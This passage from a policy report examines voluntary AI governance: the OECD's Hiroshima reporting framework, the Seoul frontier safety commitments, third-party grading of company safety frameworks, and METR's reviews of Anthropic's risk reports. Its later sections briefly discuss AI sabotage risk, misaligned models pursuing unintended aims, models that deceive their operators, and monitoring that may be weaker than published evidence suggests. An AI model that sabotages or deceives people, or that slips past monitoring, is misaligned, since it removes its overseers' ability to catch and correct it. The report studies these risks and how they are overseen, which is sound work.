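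If the EU doesn't get the votes, its fallback is for the member states to join alongside it. That could take years, because their governments would have to accept the Commission's proposal and each country would then have to complete its own procedures. But the fallback would be better for reviewing individual states than the EU's first choice. Every member state that joined would have to submit its own report to the Conference, so other governments could question Germany, for example, directly instead of going through the Commission.

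## How does the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima code work?

The reporting framework for the Hiroshima code needed no ratifications or voting rules, so it is already running, unlike the AI convention's follow-up. Organisations answer a questionnaire about how they manage the risks of their AI systems, and the OECD publishes the answers in full without judging whether they are true or good enough. By 30 November 2026, the OECD's register held 60 reports. The first round, which began in February 2025, produced 25 of them. The OECD published the other 35 from October 2026 onwards, after launching a second version of the questionnaire.

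### Eleven actions and no pass mark

In May 2023 the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to start talks on generative AI, which they called the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington policy organisations, describe what followed. In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers adopted a set of principles for everyone involved in AI and the more detailed code for developers of advanced systems.

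*広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for new filers from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists all eleven of the code's actions. Developers should look for risks and reduce them before releasing a system, and watch for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose their risk management policies. They should guard their systems against hackers and insiders, protect personal data and intellectual property, and help users recognise AI-generated content where technically feasible. The other three actions are to give priority to safety research, support international technical standards, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and global health.

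The Hiroshima code sets no numerical requirements. A company that tests a model for an afternoon and one that tests it for three months can both truthfully say they looked for risks, so any difference between them has to appear in their reports.

G7 ministers asked for a way to monitor the code in a declaration made in Trento in March 2024. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer on 20 organisations in ten countries, including start-ups, research institutions and AI auditing firms, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). A task force of 17 organisations, some of which may also have taken part in the pilot, advised on the design. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of those 17 filed a report in the first round.

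### From the form to the register

An organisation may file a report if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or in another country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups, so DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot take part. By Bogen and colleagues' count, the rule also excludes companies from 13 countries whose governments support the process as members of the HAIP Friends Group, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13 (Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus) might qualify through the EU.

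The first version of the form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Examples of what filers describe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | testing before release, outside experts |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | privacy, copyright, protection of model weights |
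| Transparency reporting | 5 | documents on what a system can do, sources of training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | staff training, sharing of incident reports |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | labels and watermarks |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | research on bias, security and social risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | digital literacy, the UN's development goals |

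Some of the questions are specific, such as "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" and "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" Others, such as the request for examples of projects that support the UN's goals, invite promotional answers. A few combine several questions in one answer box. Question 1e covers whether a company measures risk with numbers, whether outsiders can report problems to it, and whether it rewards them for doing so. A company can easily answer two of these and omit the third.

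The OECD estimates in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that the form takes three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can gather the information. Filers must leave out anything confidential, and they confirm that their answers are accurate.

Before publishing a report, the OECD's secretariat checks that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. The rules, in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, state that the secretariat will not assess the report's substance. This has been so from the start, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025). The OECD then publishes the full report on its AI website, and the organisation can appear under the OECD's *HAIP Brand*.

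Nobody grades the answers or rejects them for being vague or weak. The secretariat could send back a form with a blank answer, but a sentence referring readers to the company's website counts as an answer if the link works. The OECD can query a report privately to a limited extent, since it may ask for supporting information that it won't publish or for an extra submission between annual reports. The register does not record these requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the OECD has ever made one.

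Organisations must complete the form at least every twelve months to keep their listing, though elsewhere the OECD only "invites" them to update it. It may take an organisation off the brand page on four grounds:

- the organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible country;
- it has not completed the form for more than a year;
- it ignored a request for an extra submission;
- it acted out of line with its own report, or gave information that it knew to be untrue.

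The last ground goes further than the Paris Agreement committee's powers over climate plans, because it covers what a company does as well as whether it filed a report. But the rules do not specify who looks for such cases or who may report them, and the secretariat does not check the content of reports. In practice, the OECD would need a journalist, a regulator or a former employee to bring it evidence, and the most it could then do is remove the company's name and logo from a web page.

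Reporting has kept only loosely to the annual deadline so far. The first reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are dated 15 April 2025 and their second ones 2 October 2026, almost eighteen months later. The OECD probably caused some of that delay, since it published 31 reports on that October day and 16 of them list the second quarter of 2026 as their reporting period.

### The first round

The OECD had all 25 first-round reports by the end of 2025. Amazon, the only organisation that had pledged early but was missing from the first batch, filed on 31 October, six and a half months after the deadline. Nine of the 25 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. None were British, French or Italian, although all three countries are in the G7 and the questionnaire was developed under Italy's presidency.

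Five of the large developers took part in the first round and five had a report in the second, but the two groups differ slightly. The first-round page counts below come from Bogen and colleagues' annex.

| Developer | First report | Pages | Report since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 15 April 2025 | 60 | yes |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 30 | yes |
| Google | 18 April 2025 | 28 | yes |
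| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | 10 | yes |
| Amazon | 31 October 2025 | 23 | no |
| Cohere | none | – | yes |
| Mistral AI | none | – | no, but pledged in May 2026 |
| Meta | none | – | no |
| xAI | none | – | no |

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the round that offers "preliminary insights" from 20 organisations. The OECD's website now describes it as an analysis of all 25 reports, but the last five, including Amazon's, arrived after it came out.

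The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the main findings. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Companies with consumer products tended to publish documents about each model or system, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed this information in contracts the public can't read. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or similar tools, which the bigger firms were still piloting. Companies also had more contact with governments and universities than with civil society.

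Several filers told the OECD that preparing their reports had been useful internally, because their engineers, lawyers and executives had to work out who was responsible for what. This benefit is plausible and does not depend on anyone reading the reports.

The ten findings name no company, so they do not amount to a review of individual companies. Some also go further than one round of reports can support. The summary states that investment in AI safety is growing, and the OECD (2025) announced the analysis as evidence of "growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers". There was no earlier round to compare against, so these claims of growth must rest on the companies' own accounts.

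In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (2025), the trade journalist Frank Hersey pointed out that many of the organisations in the analysis cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach. If EU legislation did influence them, some of the good practice in the reports would exist without the Hiroshima code. Hersey also found that the reports varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure.

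### One question, two answers

The reports by Anthropic and OpenAI, which the OECD's website dates to the same evening, show how wide that variation could be. The form's first question is how an organisation defines and classifies different types of AI risk, including "unreasonable" ones.

OpenAI's long answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) starts with the Preparedness Framework, the safety framework under which the company scores its models' capabilities in several categories of risk. A model that scores "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that scores "Critical" needs them before further development. OpenAI also sorts risks by type, likelihood and impact into those it can accept, must reduce or cannot accept. The answer then lists eight areas of concern, from help with chemical and biological attacks to bias against particular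 groups.

Anthropic's answer, in a 2025 report also titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, is a single sentence that refers the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. Most of its other answers take the same form, so the report covers 39 questions in only ten pages.

Readers who want to compare the two companies on this question therefore have to leave the OECD's website, and the linked material may have changed since Anthropic cited it in April 2025. A later version of that material, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, describes a compliance framework for SB 53, a Californian law that the governor signed more than five months after Anthropic filed, so the answer has changed under the report's original date. This also makes it hard to compare Anthropic in 2025 with Anthropic in 2026, unless somebody saved the old page.

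A longer answer isn't necessarily more informative, though. In its answer, OpenAI mentions "defined risk thresholds" without giving one and does not explain how capable a model must be to count as "High". Anthropic's website may well have been more informative than OpenAI's eight bullet points, but a reader can't tell from the two reports.

In the same section, both companies ticked "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks. These answers are directly comparable, but we learn very little from them because neither company had to give the number of reports or an example of what it had changed as a result.

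Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the 25 first-round reports and found similar problems throughout. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as users of other people's systems. About a third relied heavily on links. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates, and most did not separate current practices from plans.

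The assessment also found that companies under intense public scrutiny, with plenty of staff to write a detailed report, sometimes gave less detail than others and referred readers to documents written for other purposes. It acknowledges an innocent explanation, that a company subject to several disclosure schemes will naturally write one set of documents and link to it each time. Linking to existing documents still defeats the purpose of a common questionnaire.

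### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It keeps the seven sections but changes some of the questions. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, filers now choose from set answers and add text, whereas they previously wrote almost everything themselves. The OECD (2026) also separated model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It updated the form to account for AI agents, and filers can refer to tools in the OECD's public catalogue of methods for trustworthy AI.

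The new form is meant for small and medium-sized firms, many of which had struggled with the old one. A company that builds a product on another company's model often doesn't know how the supplier chose its training data, and may have nobody with time to find out. After its G7 presidency in 2025, Canada's government had already published a toolkit for such firms that identified three of the code's eleven actions as especially hard for them. Some firms also faced obstacles unrelated to their size. TELUS Digital, a large Canadian company, had marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

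The OECD's second reason is economic. Its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said at the launch that letting a broad range of organisations show their practices would help firms of all sizes adopt AI. That is a reasonable aim for an economic organisation, but it differs from monitoring the few companies that build the most powerful models.

The new version's set answers make frontier developers easier to compare, and a developer no longer has to guess whether to write as a developer or a deployer. If four frontier developers say they use outside testers and a fifth says it doesn't, a reader can see that quickly. But a ticked box looks the same whether the testers had a model for two days or two months. The new form will be more useful than the old one for frontier developers only if they also fill in the text boxes properly.

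Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate "HAIP-lite" for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations of others. The OECD instead kept one framework with different routes through it. This is simpler to run, but it means that chatbot start-ups and frontier model developers appear on the same list with the same logo.

### Who has filed since

By the time the new form launched in May 2026, 57 organisations had pledged to complete it, according to the Japanese ministry. Six months later, just over 20 of them had a report on the register. Other organisations, including Anthropic and Hitachi, filed reports without appearing on the OECD's published list of pledges. All 35 reports on the register came out after the launch, so they presumably use the new form, although the register does not show which version each organisation used.

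Sixteen of the 35 reports came from organisations that had taken part in the first round, and 19 from newcomers. Ten of the newcomers are French. The first round had no French reports, so France's G7 presidency seems to have helped recruit the country's companies. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Cohere, a Canadian company, is the only well-known developer of large language models among the 19.

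The headline total rose by 40 per cent between the rounds, but the number of leading model developers stayed at five because Cohere joined and Amazon left.

Nine first-round organisations had not filed again by 30 November: Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA, KYP.ai, AI21, Milestone, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education service. By then their reports were all more than a year old, so the OECD could have removed any of the nine from the brand page. The first five listed had also pledged in May to use the new form.

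### The case for it

Before the framework existed, each company reported on its promises in its own way. Speakers at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, including Cohere, described the responses to earlier voluntary commitments as patchy and the overlapping requests as a burden. According to MLex, experts there thought legislation might be needed, but that the Hiroshima process was at least standardising the questions in the meantime. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) similarly argued for a common format. The group represents employers and has an obvious interest in a scheme that companies join, in its words, "at the discretion of individual organizations", but its argument is sound, because missing answers are easier to spot when every company gets the same questions.

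The form also takes little time to complete. Three to four hours is probably too low an estimate for a report like Microsoft's, which ran to 60 pages, but the time required can hardly be what keeps Meta and xAI from filing. A company with poor safety practices can spare that time as easily as one with good practices, so filing proves very little.

Of the framework's benefits, learning between firms has produced the most tangible results. The Japanese ministry analysed the first-round reports question by question and produced a guide for newcomers, with common approaches and good examples. Three Japanese academics, Arisa Ema, Fumiko Kudo and Toshiya Jitsuzumi, had already written a handbook on how to organise the work inside a company. Neither would have been much use without a stock of public reports or the experience of the people who wrote them. A firm can use such a guide to improve its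 safety testing or just to describe that testing better. Bogen and colleagues surveyed filers on whether the process had encouraged changes to internal policies, but their published findings don't include a count of the replies.

### The case against it

The most basic problem is that companies choose whether to report. The OECD's analysis covers how 20 willing organisations describe their own work, so its findings can't be generalised to the industry. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 filers, so their study has the same limitation. To reduce this problem, Bogen and colleagues surveyed a wider group, and about half of their 110 respondents knew of the framework but not in any detail. However, they recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness among AI companies in general may be even lower.

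The Brookings paper is the fullest outside assessment so far. According to its disclosures, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all fund Brookings, and one of the paper's ten authors had moved to a policy job at Amazon's cloud division by the time it appeared. The paper is fairly critical of how the largest developers answered, which suggests that these ties did not soften it much.

The second objection is that nobody verifies the answers. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who audited them and what they found. Readers could then tell which claims had been checked, and the framework would stay voluntary and require very little from the OECD. They also want companies to mark which measures are in place and which are only planned.

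Filers have resisted going any further. The Tokyo researchers proposed a system for scoring reports and met objections, and the OECD also heard strong opposition to any ranking, on the grounds that it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The concern about honesty has some merit. If nobody checks the answers, a company that admits to a weakness will look worse than one that hides it behind general language, and a ranking would add to that disadvantage. But this is also a good reason to check the answers, because without checks or comparisons a careful company gets little credit for its work and a careless one risks nothing by being vague.

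Lastly, no one publicly follows up on missing reports. The OECD knows who pledged, who filed and when each report turns a year old. As a first step, it could with little effort publish those three facts in a table on its website without judging any answers, much as the Cartagena Protocol's secretariat does its count. Amazon would be on that table for a second time, because it had not replaced its first report by 31 October 2026. Its pledge of May 2026 had no deadline, only a suggestion to file by 1 September to be included in the OECD's next analysis.

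## What did AI companies promise in Seoul, and who has checked?

Amazon was more punctual with its Seoul promise than with the OECD's questionnaire. It published a safety framework in February 2025, the month the Seoul commitments required one, and eleven of the other nineteen signatories have also published one. This count comes from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American nonprofit that mainly tests AI models for dangerous abilities. No official body keeps such a count.

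Outsiders have done the rest of the checking too, some by counting the frameworks and others by grading them. METR has also examined a few companies from the inside, with their permission.

### What the signatories agreed to

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Five concern the first outcome, managing risk, and set out steps for a company to follow. It assesses the risks of its frontier models before it deploys them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company mitigates it. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below each threshold, and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, it does not develop or deploy the model. Under the fifth paragraph, it keeps investing in its ability to do all this.

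Suppose a company decides that it won't tolerate a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and its tests suggest that a new model can. The company might train the model to refuse such requests, add filters that block the answers, and tighten security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It then has to check whether these safeguards work. If users can still get round them, the company must not release the model and may also have to stop developing it, because the promise covers development as well as deployment.

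The outcome in this example depends on where the company sets its threshold, which the signatories left to each company. They agreed, according to the text on ETO AGORA, that a company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations and take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But these conditions don't settle how much risk is too much. A company could set its threshold at a model that gives a would-be attacker any real help, or only at one that might help kill thousands.

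Of the three AI instruments, the Seoul commitments are the closest to a pure pledge, because the AI convention places the same basic obligations on all Parties and the Hiroshima code lists the same eleven actions for everyone.

The second outcome, accountability, has one paragraph, which gives no role to anyone outside the company. In it, companies promise to keep the commitments in the first five paragraphs by developing internal governance and assigning people and resources to the job.

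The third outcome, transparency, gives outsiders a limited role. Companies promise to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, subject to the exceptions for risk and commercial secrets. They also promise to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore meet this commitment by saying so.

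The commitments give a modest role to a company's home government, meaning the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. It may advise on thresholds and receive information that is too sensitive to publish, either directly or through a body it appoints. Eleven of the twenty signatories are American, and none is British. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The UK is therefore not the home government of any signatory, although it organised the commitments with South Korea and publishes the official list of signatories.

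At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU pledged to work together to identify thresholds for severe risks, according to Freshfields. If they had agreed on common thresholds, companies would have had a reference point for their own.

There were early reasons to doubt that voluntary promises would be enough. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly raised this with the responsible UK department and asked when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to the magazine's article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

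### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed in May 2024. The UK government added four more to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The table shows what each of the twenty companies had published by December 2025, with asterisks marking the four added later.

| Published by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework, first version older than the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
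| Framework, first version after the Seoul summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic*, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia*, xAI |
| Something related | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| No framework | 01.AI*, Inflection AI, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Three companies could therefore meet the deadline with a document they already had. Magic and Naver published theirs later in 2024. The other seven frameworks date from 2025, mostly from the days around the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, promising a final version within three months, and took about six.

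The frameworks are similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that they explain how companies will test for severe risks and reduce them through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that the frameworks focus mostly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, hacking, and models that act on their own. It adds that companies often do not explicitly connect a model's abilities to the real-world harm they might cause.

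Sources disagree even on how many frameworks are missing. METR lists six companies without one and treats IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM has summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung has a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that have failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese ones. The count of eight seems right given the wording of the commitment, since the companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks" and neither IBM nor Samsung has published one.

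Some of the eight could argue that they don't build the models the commitments cover, and so have no risks to write about. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection, for example, had lost its chief executive and much of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) would find this argument harder to make, because both still compete to build large general-purpose models.

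### Paris and New Delhi

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, but the governments there did not check each signatory. In their main statement, they noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but not who had kept them. The United States and the UK declined to sign the statement. The governments also did not set the common thresholds they had discussed in Seoul.

That week, the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, released a Seoul Commitment Tracker that rated each company. The group concluded that companies had fallen short of their promises, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. It also credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing dangers that safety experts take seriously, such as biological weapons and models that deceive the people who run them.

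At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers made new voluntary commitments to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These had little to do with severe risks, and the summit didn't set a new date for the missing frameworks. The Seoul commitments contain only one deadline, so a company that missed it has had no later deadline to meet.

### Grading the documents

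The most detailed grading of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. A company that disagrees with its score can therefore see where it lost marks.

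Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The criteria fall into four groups, and the table compares the median in each with the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
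| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| All criteria | 18% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage, but a company could score three times the median just by adopting what its competitors have already put in writing. This peer ceiling answers the complaint that it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of a century-old one like aviation. The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries and don't have to wait for new science.

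All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining thresholds for how much risk they will accept. They often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. If a company promises to stop at an "unacceptable" level of risk but never defines that level, nobody can show that it should have stopped. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, under which it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

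The frameworks also give companies wide discretion over how to act. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as a pause, and they often leave unclear who has the final say. Several companies measure their risks relative to those of competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow and still comply with their own frameworks.

The second Seoul outcome covered accountability, and results were uneven. Only Anthropic described in any detail a role close to a dedicated risk officer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in other industries are responsible for reporting unwelcome findings to managers.

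### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assessed nine companies in the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The index uses 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

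| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Seoul signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | no |
| xAI | F | D | yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | no |
| Mistral | F | F | yes |

The institute acknowledged that several American companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU. It still thought the documents had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the internal Safety Advisory Group. It couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement.

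Mistral and Z.ai still had no full framework, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral came last of the nine.

### Why the graders differ, and what they can't see

Both groups ranked Anthropic highest, but 34 per cent makes its framework look much weaker than a B- does. Much of the difference comes from the grading methods. SaferAI measured how much of a demanding checklist the company's written framework covered, while the institute's experts applied their own judgement and weights. The experts also graded a later version, because Anthropic rewrote the framework between the two assessments.

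The institute used considerable judgement in grading companies without a framework. Mistral and Z.ai had both failed to publish one, yet Mistral got an F for safety frameworks and Z.ai a D-. The institute explains that Z.ai's grade largely reflects Chinese regulation. That may be a fair way to judge how safe a company is, but it gives Z.ai some credit for a promise it had not kept.

Some of the institute's other indicators have little to do with safety practice. The section on information sharing covers whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. These are two of 37 indicators, so they can't have moved the grades much, but a company that disagrees with the institute's politics has grounds to complain about them.

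Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and the four companies that didn't answer ranked last. Readers can't tell from a grade whether a company that told the graders nothing is careless or merely secretive. They also can't see how far the seven experts disagreed, because the institute averages their marks and keeps the individual ones confidential.

The index omits 13 of the 20 Seoul signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. SaferAI covered all the companies with a framework, but checked only whether their documents contained commitments, not whether those commitments were good. Stelling and colleagues warn that documents may not reflect what companies do. A company could score well with a careful framework that its engineers ignore, and would score badly if it had good practices but documented them thinly.

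The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept them inconsistently. They did best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. Part of that difference may reflect what the researchers could observe, because outsiders can see a watermark but can hardly inspect a company's defences against theft.

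### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and has revised it often. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 2.2 in May 2025, version 3.0 in February 2026 and four revisions since then.

Version 3.0 made the most important change. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to hold back if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, though with exceptions. Under Version 2, for example, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained in October 2026 that the new version had abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. He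 also criticized a separate "frontier compliance framework" as weaker and said it had no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply and summarises it as defending both changes as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argued more broadly that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works much better when the company is at the front of the field. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict safeguards against biological misuse.

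The Seoul promise was valuable because it was fixed in advance, though there is some case for flexibility. A rule from 2023 might require a company to stop because of a test that researchers no longer trust, and a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors are doing, and a company will always be able to find a competitor that isn't stopping.

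The Future of Life Institute's panel urged Anthropic to reverse the change and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers described a "moving goalpost". Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

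It is unclear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments. The introduction to the commitments allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if the companies publicly explain the changes and their reasons. Anthropic published its new version and has defended it openly, which is better than some of its peers have done. Stelling and colleagues found that commitments in several frameworks had weakened without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a retreat without a record of changes.

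The fourth paragraph of the commitments, which contains the promise not to develop or deploy, is more awkward for Anthropic. A critic could say that Anthropic's framework no longer meets that commitment because the framework includes no unilateral duty to stop. Anthropic could answer that the paragraph describes an approach, which may evolve. Nobody has the authority to decide which reading is right.

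### Letting METR in

Reading a framework isn't enough to tell whether a company is following it. Someone has to see evidence from inside the company, and so far that has happened only when the company agreed.

Anthropic has gone furthest. It now publishes Risk Reports arguing that the dangers from its models are acceptably low, and it has asked METR to review them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a 2025 trial run in which METR saw unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, received written answers to its questions and interviewed staff.

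The October 2026 review was lighter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one section of the August report, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact anything, but it removed nothing. Anthropic's comments led to small changes, mostly in wording, and none to the conclusions.

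Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Unpublished examples also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

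That last point is a good argument for inside access, because SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute could not have found it from public evidence. METR's reasons for agreeing are just as useful. A reader who saw only the headline might have felt reassured, but a low risk that depends on limited capabilities will not stay low as the models improve.

Only Anthropic could act on the findings. METR can't order a company to improve its monitoring or delay a model, and the Seoul commitments don't require any government to read the review or respond to it. Publication adds pressure, and METR's criticism sometimes leads to changes. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Risk Report had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI that automates research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly.

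### Wider access, and its limits

Anthropic announced better terms five days before the October review came out. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team gets access much like an employee's. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic gave up its right to block publication but can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

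Two publications on 5 November 2026 showed what more access could bring. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which went beyond the narrow categories it had described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR was able to list in general terms what was missing, so readers know that evidence was removed and roughly how much.

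The other publication concerned one of Anthropic's own thresholds, an early warning about AI that accelerates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had now met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It said it was not relying on what it had observed in current models, so it didn't concede METR's point about the July models.

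METR's review may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic made it. The company had written the threshold and judged when it had reached it, and its own policy determined what followed. An outside reviewer could only make it harder for the company to hide a late or doubtful judgement.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up an audit.

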